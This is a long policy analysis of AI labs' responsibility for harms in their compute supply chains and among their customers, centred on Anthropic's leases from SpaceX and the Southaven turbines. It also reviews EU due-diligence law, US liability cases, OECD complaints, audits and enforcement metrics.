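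Kowalski (2026) gives the exit date for Google in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. The third contract is the least flexible, and Anthropic has others like it. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. A lab with such a contract has little leverage after signing, so it has to ask for conditions beforehand.

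SpaceX depends heavily on Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 43% of SpaceX's revenue if Google paid its new fees and the rest of the business stayed level.

SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that it could manage without Anthropic because the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or to its own models. It had a reason to say so, because it was explaining why it didn't have to file the contracts, and it would have had to file them if its business substantially depended on them. It had also struggled to use Colossus 1 itself, as Constantin reported. But advanced chips are scarce, and other labs would probably want the machines.

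By a rough estimate, a split would hurt Anthropic and SpaceX about equally at first. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing power, or about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. At that ratio, losing $3.1 billion worth of computing a month would cost it $6.4 billion in monthly revenue. It would save $3.1 billion in rent, leaving it $3.3 billion worse off. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for each month the machines stood idle. The ratio is crude because some computing trains future models and earns nothing yet.

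How quickly each side could replace the other matters more, and SpaceX seems to have the advantage. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, warns that the SpaceX agreements could end in spring 2027, before the replacement capacity arrives. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or include a right to terminate. Nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027.

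Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a different kind of hold over Anthropic, because they sell it computing power, invest in it, compete with it and buy its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Forlini reports, that they could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it. Anthropic has built software that moves work between different suppliers' chips, which should make a threat to leave any one supplier more believable but wouldn't help much in a general shortage.

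### The turbines at Southaven

SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity as soon as SpaceX wanted, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that Mississippi had decided such equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit.

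Sources differ on the number of turbines. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) identified 59 from communications between regulators and the company. By July, state regulators had counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes.

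The money explains the hurry. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. If all the plant's power went to computing, that would come to

1,775 × $10 million to $12 million = $17.8 billion to $21.3 billion a year

or roughly $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a month. Some turbines may be spares, so the true figure is probably lower. But even a large fine would look small beside several months of that income.

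The plant allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. American permit calculations often assume equipment runs at full capacity all year, and the alleged figures don't establish how much pollution any resident has breathed. Measurements at the stacks and in nearby streets would settle much of the argument.

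Residents complain about noise as well as fumes. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant with her husband and children, told Gaffney that the constant hum keeps the children awake. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but it has done little to reduce the noise at the nearest homes. Logsdon doesn't think her family could afford to move.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, arguing that the company was running a power plant without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. The company has relied on the state's exemption for temporary equipment. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that closing the plant would threaten national security and AI innovation. A Pentagon official said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work.

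In October, the department went further and filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). But *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 November that the judge has refused to dismiss the case. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide whether the turbines were illegal.

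A lab renting computing power from SpaceX doesn't have to wait for that decision, because under the UN Principles the harm to neighbours counts even if Mississippi's exemption turns out to be valid.

### Who rents there, and on what conditions

At least three outside labs rent from SpaceX. Anthropic first took all of Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), shows that the agreements also cover Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. That connects Anthropic to the Southaven turbines. Google is renting about 110,000 chips at SpaceX's data centres, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). Neither report names the site, so it is less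 clear whether these two labs use power from Southaven.

Willison writes that Colossus 1's turbines initially ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls because the company classed them as temporary, and that credible reports link the site to more hospital admissions. Such a link is hard to prove in a city with other sources of pollution. Still, Willison quotes the writer Andy Masley as saying he would "simply not run" his computing "out of this specific data center". Masley's opinion carries some weight because he usually defends the industry and is known for challenging exaggerated claims about data centres.

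Anthropic announced its lease on 6 May, weeks after the NAACP sued over Southaven. The announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, lists the number of chips and the benefits to customers but no condition about turbines, permits or emissions. The contracts could contain such a condition that neither company has published. Anthropic and SpaceX amended their agreements several times before the end of October, and each amendment that gave SpaceX more money was an opportunity to ask for cleaner power.

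Anthropic could defend the first lease by saying that it urgently needed the chips and was only renting a data centre that already existed. That defence is reasonable, since another company would soon have rented Colossus 1 if Anthropic had not. It is weaker for the later expansion into Colossus 2, because by then Anthropic almost certainly knew about the dispute.

The reported terms of Google's contract show that SpaceX will accept conditions when a buyer insists. Google could terminate the contract after a one-month grace period if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Unfortunately, this condition rewards speed, which was SpaceX's reason for using portable turbines. Google could also have required the chips to run on properly permitted power.

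### Promises that bind only the buyer

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it will cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its American data centres cause, and that it is looking at ways to extend the promise abroad. The commitment is useful, but it doesn't require SpaceX to do anything. It's also unclear whether "our data centers" includes sites that Anthropic doesn't own.

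The promise wouldn't help Logsdon anyway. A data centre with its own turbines takes less power from the grid, so it may do little to raise her electricity bill while adding air pollution and noise. A lab that promises only to protect household bills could have a reason to prefer such sites.

Cloud providers' promises on water apply to company-wide totals. Microsoft has said it will replenish more water than it consumes by 2030, and Google aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water that its offices and data centres consume. Restoring a wetland in one river basin doesn't refill a town's reservoir in another, so a buyer should ask about water use at the particular site.

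Supplier codes go further because they bind companies other than the buyer. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, an electronics industry group whose code covers wages, working hours, safety and forced labour. Members must require at least their direct suppliers to follow it. The code is harder to enforce further down the supply chain, and the worst conditions are often at the mine. As with garment audits, enforcement also depends on inspectors looking for the right problems.

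### A clause that could work

A promise to obey the law is not enough, because the operator in Southaven says it did. A lab could ask for something more precise:

| Part | What the contract would say |
|---|---|
| Standard | Every generator serving the lab has an air permit and the pollution controls a permanent plant would need, even if the state exempts it |
| Measurement | Monitors in the exhaust stacks record nitrogen oxides continuously, and testers measure formaldehyde every three months. The operator publishes the results, the number of turbines and the hours they ran |
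| Inspector | An engineering firm that the lab and residents' representatives choose together, with the right to arrive unannounced |
| Deadline | 30 days to explain a breach and 90 days to end it, but immediate shutdown of any generator that poses an acute danger |
| Penalty | After the deadline, the operator receives no fee for computing that runs on the generator. The lab pays the money into a health fund for neighbours, and may leave if the breach continues |

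The penalty has to grow with the violation. A flat penalty of 1% of Anthropic's full monthly fee would be $31 million, less than the Southaven plant's computing might earn in a day, so an operator would pay it rather than comply. If half of Anthropic's computing ran on turbines that broke the standard, withholding the fee for that half would cost SpaceX $1.55 billion a month.

Any penalty money should go to the neighbours, because a lab that kept it would profit from the pollution. Even so, the lab will be tempted to overlook a breach when it badly needs the machines. The inspector should therefore publish the findings without asking the lab's permission, and the lab should have to explain publicly why it waived a penalty.

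For a new site, the contract can require permitted power before the lab pays anything. Anthropic owes the three big clouds payment only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean. If a contract doesn't count a data centre as delivered until its power is permitted, the operator has a strong reason to obtain the permits first. The lab also has to set a delivery date that leaves time to obtain them.

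The same structure could cover other harms. The operator could report its monthly water use and accept a lower limit during droughts. Inspectors could interview construction workers off site, without their managers. A lab could ask a chip maker for a list of its smelters and evidence from independent checks of each. These clauses are harder to enforce than one about turbines, because factory managers can prepare for a visit and a smelter may mix metal from many mines.

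SpaceX might refuse all this while other customers are waiting. Anthropic's best opportunity will probably come in early 2027, when it can first give notice. It could also offer something in return, since Nike's suppliers seem to have improved most when they got help as well as inspections. If Anthropic paid a 1% higher fee, SpaceX would have another $372 million a year for pollution controls, which an operator can add without shutting down its data centre.

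A tenant can do only so much about a shared power plant. SpaceX trains Grok at Colossus 2, so the turbines might keep running for Grok even if every outside lab left. Google and Reflection AI could put more of SpaceX's income at risk by each asking for a similar clause, and they could do this without making an agreement with Anthropic. The government's support for the plant also gives SpaceX a political reason to resist, though cleaner exhaust wouldn't make Grok less useful to the Pentagon.

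### When the lab chooses the site

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land, secure the power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing power from them for $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. This should give Anthropic more influence than it has at Colossus, because it can refuse a site or a power source before construction starts.

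A lab that approves a plan for a gas plant beside a neighbourhood and finances the equipment has helped to make the pollution possible, so it will also have less room to call itself merely linked to the harm. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas infrastructure. Climate Power is a campaign group, and any ranking of companies by pollution depends on how it divides a shared site's pollution between owner and tenant. But Collins's *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's prospectus, that the company itself expects to rely on natural gas.

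Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's computing could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. The estimate is based on planned capacity, some of which may never be built. Anthropic can still change much of that plan by choosing different sites, paying for cleaner power or accepting later delivery. It won't need SpaceX's agreement to do so for the data centres it leases directly.

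## What the law requires and how outsiders can check

Most of what the UN Guiding Principles recommend is still voluntary for labs and cloud providers, and the laws that do bind these companies tend to cover their suppliers better than their customers. From July 2029, for example, an EU directive may require Anthropic to investigate the gas turbines that power its rented chips, but probably not a dating app that uses Claude.

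Outsiders can use several laws and procedures to hold a company to account, but these differ a lot in what they can achieve:

| Law or procedure | Binding? | Does it cover what customers do? | Can it get money for a victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly only what a lab has to tell them | No |
| EU due diligence directive | Yes, from 2029 | Mostly not | Possibly, through national courts |
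| American lawsuits | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, but the victim may have to prove what the supplier knew |
| Complaint under the OECD's guidelines | No | Yes | Only if the company agrees |
| Shareholder proposal | Usually not | If the proposal asks about it | No |
| Audits agreed with the White House | No | Apparently not | No |

### What labs have to tell the companies that use their models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep current technical information for regulators and for companies that build the model into their own products, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The Act's annexes list what those companies should receive, including the model's intended tasks, integration instructions, and the provider's acceptable use policy. Developers of free and open-source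 models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

A toymaker should therefore learn from the lab whether it may put the model in a children's toy, but this duty doesn't require the lab to check that the toymaker complies. Labs with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, so they can't ignore misuse on a very large scale. One insurer rejecting claims without human review probably wouldn't be misuse on that scale.

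A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider itself, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Regulators will generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that this threshold is hard to apply when nobody outside the original lab knows how much computing power the training used, and that the European Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. A company that does reach it takes on duties only for the change it made.

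If the original model took 10^26 operations to train, a third of that is 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $46 million at the chip speed and price assumed earlier. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with 10^23 operations uses about a 330th of that third, and would normally take on no duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. A regulator could argue that a change that took little compute is still significant if its effects are dangerous, because the test mentions systemic risk, but the FAQ's wording makes that argument hard to sustain. The dating-app studio is even further from the threshold, since it only wrote instructions for Claude and didn't modify the model.

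### Who has to follow the EU's due diligence directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) turns parts of the voluntary standards into law. It requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment, prevent or end it, and report on what they did. The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and cut it back with *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the result a "massive rollback", but also a landmark for corporate accountability.

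The changes took effect on 18 March 2026. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the due diligence rules into national law, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). Companies have to comply from 26 July 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*.

The new version covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million in the original. For a foreign company, only turnover inside the EU counts, and the threshold is also €1.5 billion. A company has to meet its test two years in a row.

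Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year at that rate. It would pass the directive's threshold if only about 4% of that came from the EU. The directive may therefore apply to Anthropic but not to its French competitor Mistral, which probably employs too few people.

Another test covers companies that earn more than €75 million in royalties from licences or franchises and have more than €275 million in turnover. The agreements must also give the licensees a common identity, a common business concept and uniform methods. These conditions fit a restaurant franchise much better than an AI lab that licenses a model such as Claude to a bank.

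### Why the directive covers turbines better than chatbots

The directive covers harm from a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes any business partner on the supply side whose work relates to making the company's product or providing its service, but on the customer side only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company.

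SpaceX supplies computing power that Anthropic needs to run Claude, so SpaceX's power plant should fall within Anthropic's chain. The harms in the directive's annex include air pollution that damages people's health. A customer that uses Claude to deceive people is not distributing anything for Anthropic, so its conduct seems to fall outside the chain. The UN Principles make no such distinction between customers and suppliers.

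A victim's lawyer could try two arguments to get around this limit. The first is that an authorised reseller distributes the model on the lab's behalf, though the words "transport and storage" suggest that the drafters were thinking of physical goods. The second, better argument is that a hosted model's answers are part of the lab's own operations. If an app maker requests a fake nude and the lab's servers generate it, the lab has arguably done more than sell something to a wrongdoer. No court has ruled on this, and the argument wouldn't apply to an open-weight model running on the app maker's own machines.

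A company covered by the directive must first use information it can reasonably get to identify the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then investigate those areas in depth. If it can't deal with every problem at once, it can start with the worst, and regulators can't penalise it merely for leaving a less significant one until later.

### When the directive requires a company to suspend a supplier

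Suppose Anthropic investigates the turbines, asks SpaceX to clean them up, offers help and gets nowhere. As a last resort, and until somebody deals with the harm, the directive would require Anthropic to:

1. Sign no new contracts with SpaceX and extend no existing ones, where the harm arose in connection with SpaceX.
2. Suspend the part of the relationship concerned, if the law governing the contract allows it.
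3. Adopt a stronger action plan, if there is a reasonable expectation that it will work.

The 2024 version went further and required companies to end the relationship in severe cases. The new version treats suspension partly as a way to gain leverage. As long as a company's plan can reasonably be expected to succeed, regulators can't penalise it, and courts can't hold it liable under the directive, merely for continuing to deal with the supplier.

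Before it suspends a supplier, the company has to consider whether doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm than the problem itself. If so, it doesn't have to suspend the supplier, but it should be ready to explain why to the regulator. A rule like this might have helped the Congolese miners whose buyers stopped coming. If a company does suspend a supplier, it has to give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage.

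This is sensible, but a company could use an optimistic plan to justify staying in a business relationship for years. The directive requires a company that decides against suspension to monitor the harm and periodically reconsider its decision, but it doesn't say how often. A regulator could ask for deadlines and measurements in the plan, and stop treating it as credible after the company misses several deadlines.

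If a lab's contract gives it no right to suspend, the directive may not require it to suspend anything. EU countries have to provide an option to suspend in contracts under their own laws, but a contract between two American companies will usually be under American law. The European Commission has until July 2027 to publish guidance on model contract clauses, so labs negotiating before then have to write their own.

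The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a lab with $46 billion in revenue, that would be about $1.4 billion, less than half of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX each month at full delivery. A lab would notice a fine of that size, but it may be too small to make the lab give up computing power it badly needs.

### Complaints and compensation under the directive

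People who are harmed by something in a company's chain, or who reasonably think they might be, can complain directly to the company. Trade unions can complain on behalf of workers. The company has to give reasons for accepting or rejecting a complaint, and if the harm is severe, complainants are entitled to meet its representatives. If the complaint is well-founded, the company has to act on it. Complainants don't have to be European, so a family living beside the Southaven turbines could complain to Anthropic once the rules apply to it.

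People who are harmed might still get no money. A company that caused the harm, alone or jointly with a supplier, has to put it right as far as possible, but if only the supplier caused it, the company may choose whether to help. This is close to the UN's distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it, and it gives companies the same financial reason to claim they were less involved.

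The 2026 revision also removed an EU-wide rule on when companies are liable to victims, so national law now decides that. Where a company is liable, the victim has a right to full compensation and at least five years to sue. A court can also order the company to hand over relevant evidence if the victim presents a plausible case. That power could be the most valuable part for someone harmed through a data centre or a cloud service, because nearly all the evidence will be in the company's files.

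### What victims have to prove in American courts

The United States has no general law like the EU's directive, so a victim who wants compensation from a supplier usually has to fit the claim into older rules on helping a wrongdoer or selling a defective product. Three cases show how hard this can be.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an attack by the Islamic State group (ISIS) that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American terrorism law. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, that they recommended its videos to likely viewers, and that they removed too little of its material. To win, the family had to show that the companies had knowingly given substantial assistance to the attack itself.

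The court unanimously decided that this wasn't enough. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and nobody alleged that the attacker had used their sites to plan the attack. The family also couldn't identify any duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal purposes. The court said that a plaintiff with weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other. Failing to act can count as assistance only if the evidence of both is strong.

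The allegations in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) were much stronger. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has persecuted since 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco in 2011. They alleged that Cisco designed and maintained a surveillance system for finding Falun Gong members, whom Chinese officials then tortured. According to the complaint, Cisco advertised the system as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and engineers in California continued to support and expand the system.

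The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026 without deciding whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. The court held, by six votes to three, that judges can't create new rights to sue under that statute because only Congress can. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law against torture. The court held, by eight votes to one, that this law covers those who subject someone to torture but not those who only help.

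In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Cisco hadn't disputed that international law forbids helping with such abuses. The majority replied that Congress or other countries could provide a remedy, which offers little to plaintiffs who have spent 15 years in litigation. The decision also prevents Palestinians from suing Microsoft this way over the recordings that Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's cloud.

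The case with the most direct lessons for AI companies never reached a verdict. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had previously worked on a chatbot model. Google supplied Character.AI with cloud services and specialised chips, and in August 2024 it rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Fortune (2026).

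In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let two kinds of claim against Google go ahead. One treated Google as the maker of a component, like the supplier of a faulty car part. This required Garcia to show that the part was defective and caused the harm, or that Google had substantially helped to build the part into a product that became defective as a result. She didn't have to show that Google knew about the defect.

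The other claim was for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge, so it isn't enough that a supplier ignored warning signs or should have known. Google's researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words, and the judge decided that these warnings could support an inference that Google knew. The claim also requires substantial assistance, which routine business services don't provide. The judge distinguished Google's services from Twitter's because Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and allegedly tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

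These decisions were about whether the claims could continue, so the judge had to assume the allegations were true. Google denied them, saying in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Google, Character.AI and its founders agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement may have given the families a remedy, but other suppliers still don't know whether a jury would have held Google responsible.

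| Case | What the supplier allegedly knew | How it allegedly helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | ISIS was using its site | Gave ISIS the same service as everyone else | Too little to hold it liable |
| Cisco | China wanted the system for persecuting Falun Gong | Designed the system for that purpose and maintained it | No right to sue, even if the allegations were true |
| Google | This kind of chatbot could harm users | Supplied tailored computing, and perhaps the underlying model | Claims could proceed, then a settlement |

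A cloud provider that rents ordinary servers to a fraudulent dating app is probably in a position closer to Twitter's. Microsoft's reported work on a special area of Azure for Unit 8200 looks more like what Garcia alleged about Google. But what Microsoft knew is disputed, and a victim would still need a law to sue under.

The actual-knowledge rule in American aiding and abetting claims gives companies a reason not to look for harm. A company that avoids looking may be safer from such a claim than one that investigates, writes a worrying report and then acts too slowly, although under the UN Principles it may be responsible for what it should have known. Product liability reduces this problem because ignorance is no defence to a claim over a defective component. Legislators could reduce it further by protecting companies that investigate a credible complaint and act on it within a set time.

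### Complaints to OECD contact points

A victim without a good legal claim can complain to a national contact point. Each government that supports the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies has to run one of these offices. If the office accepts the complaint, it offers mediation. If mediation fails, the office publishes a statement, which may say whether the company followed the guidelines. It can't order the company to pay or do anything else.

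The guidelines cover customers as well as suppliers, so this is one of the few formal procedures that clearly applies when a lab ignores misuse by a deployer. The victim also doesn't have to prove that the lab had actual knowledge, because the contact point can ask whether the lab's due diligence was good enough.

The procedure can be slow. The Norwegian contact point took about four years to publish its final statement on Telenor, long after the customers' data had changed hands. The statement may still help others judge the company. Someone whose fake nude is spreading online needs help within hours, so they should go to the lab, the host and the police first.

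### What shareholders can ask

Shareholders can propose that a company publish a report or review its policies, and vote on the proposal at the annual meeting. In the United States these votes are usually advisory, but a large vote against management can embarrass a board into acting. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal on the company's human rights due diligence.

Shareholder proposals work less well at companies with a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so a proposal there can't pass unless he supports it. A privately owned lab doesn't have to hold a public vote, though its large investors can ask the same questions in private.

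A proposal is more useful if it asks for something specific. A company asked to "respect human rights" will say that it already does. It would find it harder to avoid publishing real information if asked how many complaints it had received about government customers, how many it had investigated, and how many had led to a restriction.

### The auditors six companies have agreed to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the six.

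As reported, the minimum standards for the audits are to cover the companies' internal controls, and the audits don't extend to what customers do. The standards aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor might confirm that a lab has a complaints procedure and follows it. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether an insurer had started reviewing its rejections or a toy had stopped giving dangerous advice.

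The companies could avoid repeating the mistake of the Rana Plaza audits by giving their AI auditors a wider task. An auditor could randomly sample 100 serious complaints, trace each one from the first message to the final decision, and test the customer's product again. It could also contact some of the complainants who agree to it, since the lab may have recorded a case as closed when the victim thinks nothing has changed.

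The auditors' independence will matter as much as their task. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. A contract lasting several years would help, as would letting the auditor publish its main findings without the company's approval.

### Six questions about a company's leverage

An outsider who wants to know whether a company is using its leverage well should ask about complaints, speed, changed conduct, displaced harm, wrongful suspensions and remedy. Anthropic makes a good test because it regularly publishes figures on its enforcement:

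| Question | What would answer it | What Anthropic's figures show |
|---|---|---|
| How many complaints did it receive about customers? | The number, who complained and about what | 15,079 reports that it sent to the American centre for missing and exploited children in six months |
| How quickly did it act? | The typical and slowest times from first warning to restriction | No such times |
| Did the customer's conduct change? | Tests of the customer's product before and after | 11.4 million bans in six months |
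| Did the harm move elsewhere? | Checks with other suppliers | A few individual cases |
| How many suspensions were wrong? | A fresh review of a random sample | 42,000 successful appeals in six months |
| Did the victims get a remedy? | How many people got help, and what kind | No total |

About five in six of the reports in the first figure came from Anthropic's software automatically matching uploads to known images, so the figure isn't really a count of complaints. Readers can't tell from it how many people wrote to say that a product built on Claude had harmed them, or how many of those people got an answer.

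Microsoft's response time in the Unit 8200 case was either 50 days or about seven months, depending on when you start counting. A company should count from the first credible warning, whoever sent it, and publish its slowest response times as well as its typical one. If a lab resolves 95 complaints in two days each and the other five in 90, its median is two days, but those five may be about its most valuable customers.

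The number of bans Anthropic issues doesn't show how its customers' conduct changed. To measure that, a lab could follow up with the customers it has warned. Suppose it warns 200 deployers about unsafe products and tests the products again after 90 days. It finds that 140 have fixed the problem, 30 have changed nothing, and 30 have moved to another lab's model. The lab could report an 85% success rate by counting the 30 that moved as successes, but only 70% are known to have fixed the problem. To find out whether the harm had stopped in the 30 products that moved, the lab would have to test them on their new models.

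Anthropic's report on the dating-app studio is more informative than its totals of banned accounts, because it describes the other companies' models and the hosting that the studio used, which those companies can act on. But Anthropic can't easily find out whether the studio reopened with a different model, and the ban totals won't show this either. Each lab could publish how many warnings it received from other labs and how many it acted on, without discussing prices or agreeing on which customers to drop.

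Successful appeals show that at least one ban in about 270 was wrong. A lab that published only its total number of bans would look better the more people it banned, so it should also publish the number of successful appeals.

Remedy is the hardest to assess, partly because the lab often doesn't owe one. If Anthropic was only linked to the dating fraud, the studio would be responsible for compensation under the UN Principles, and it is unlikely to offer any. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's published totals whether anyone told the apps' users the truth or returned their money. If the payments went through Apple's and Google's app stores, the two companies could probably have identified the customers and refunded them.
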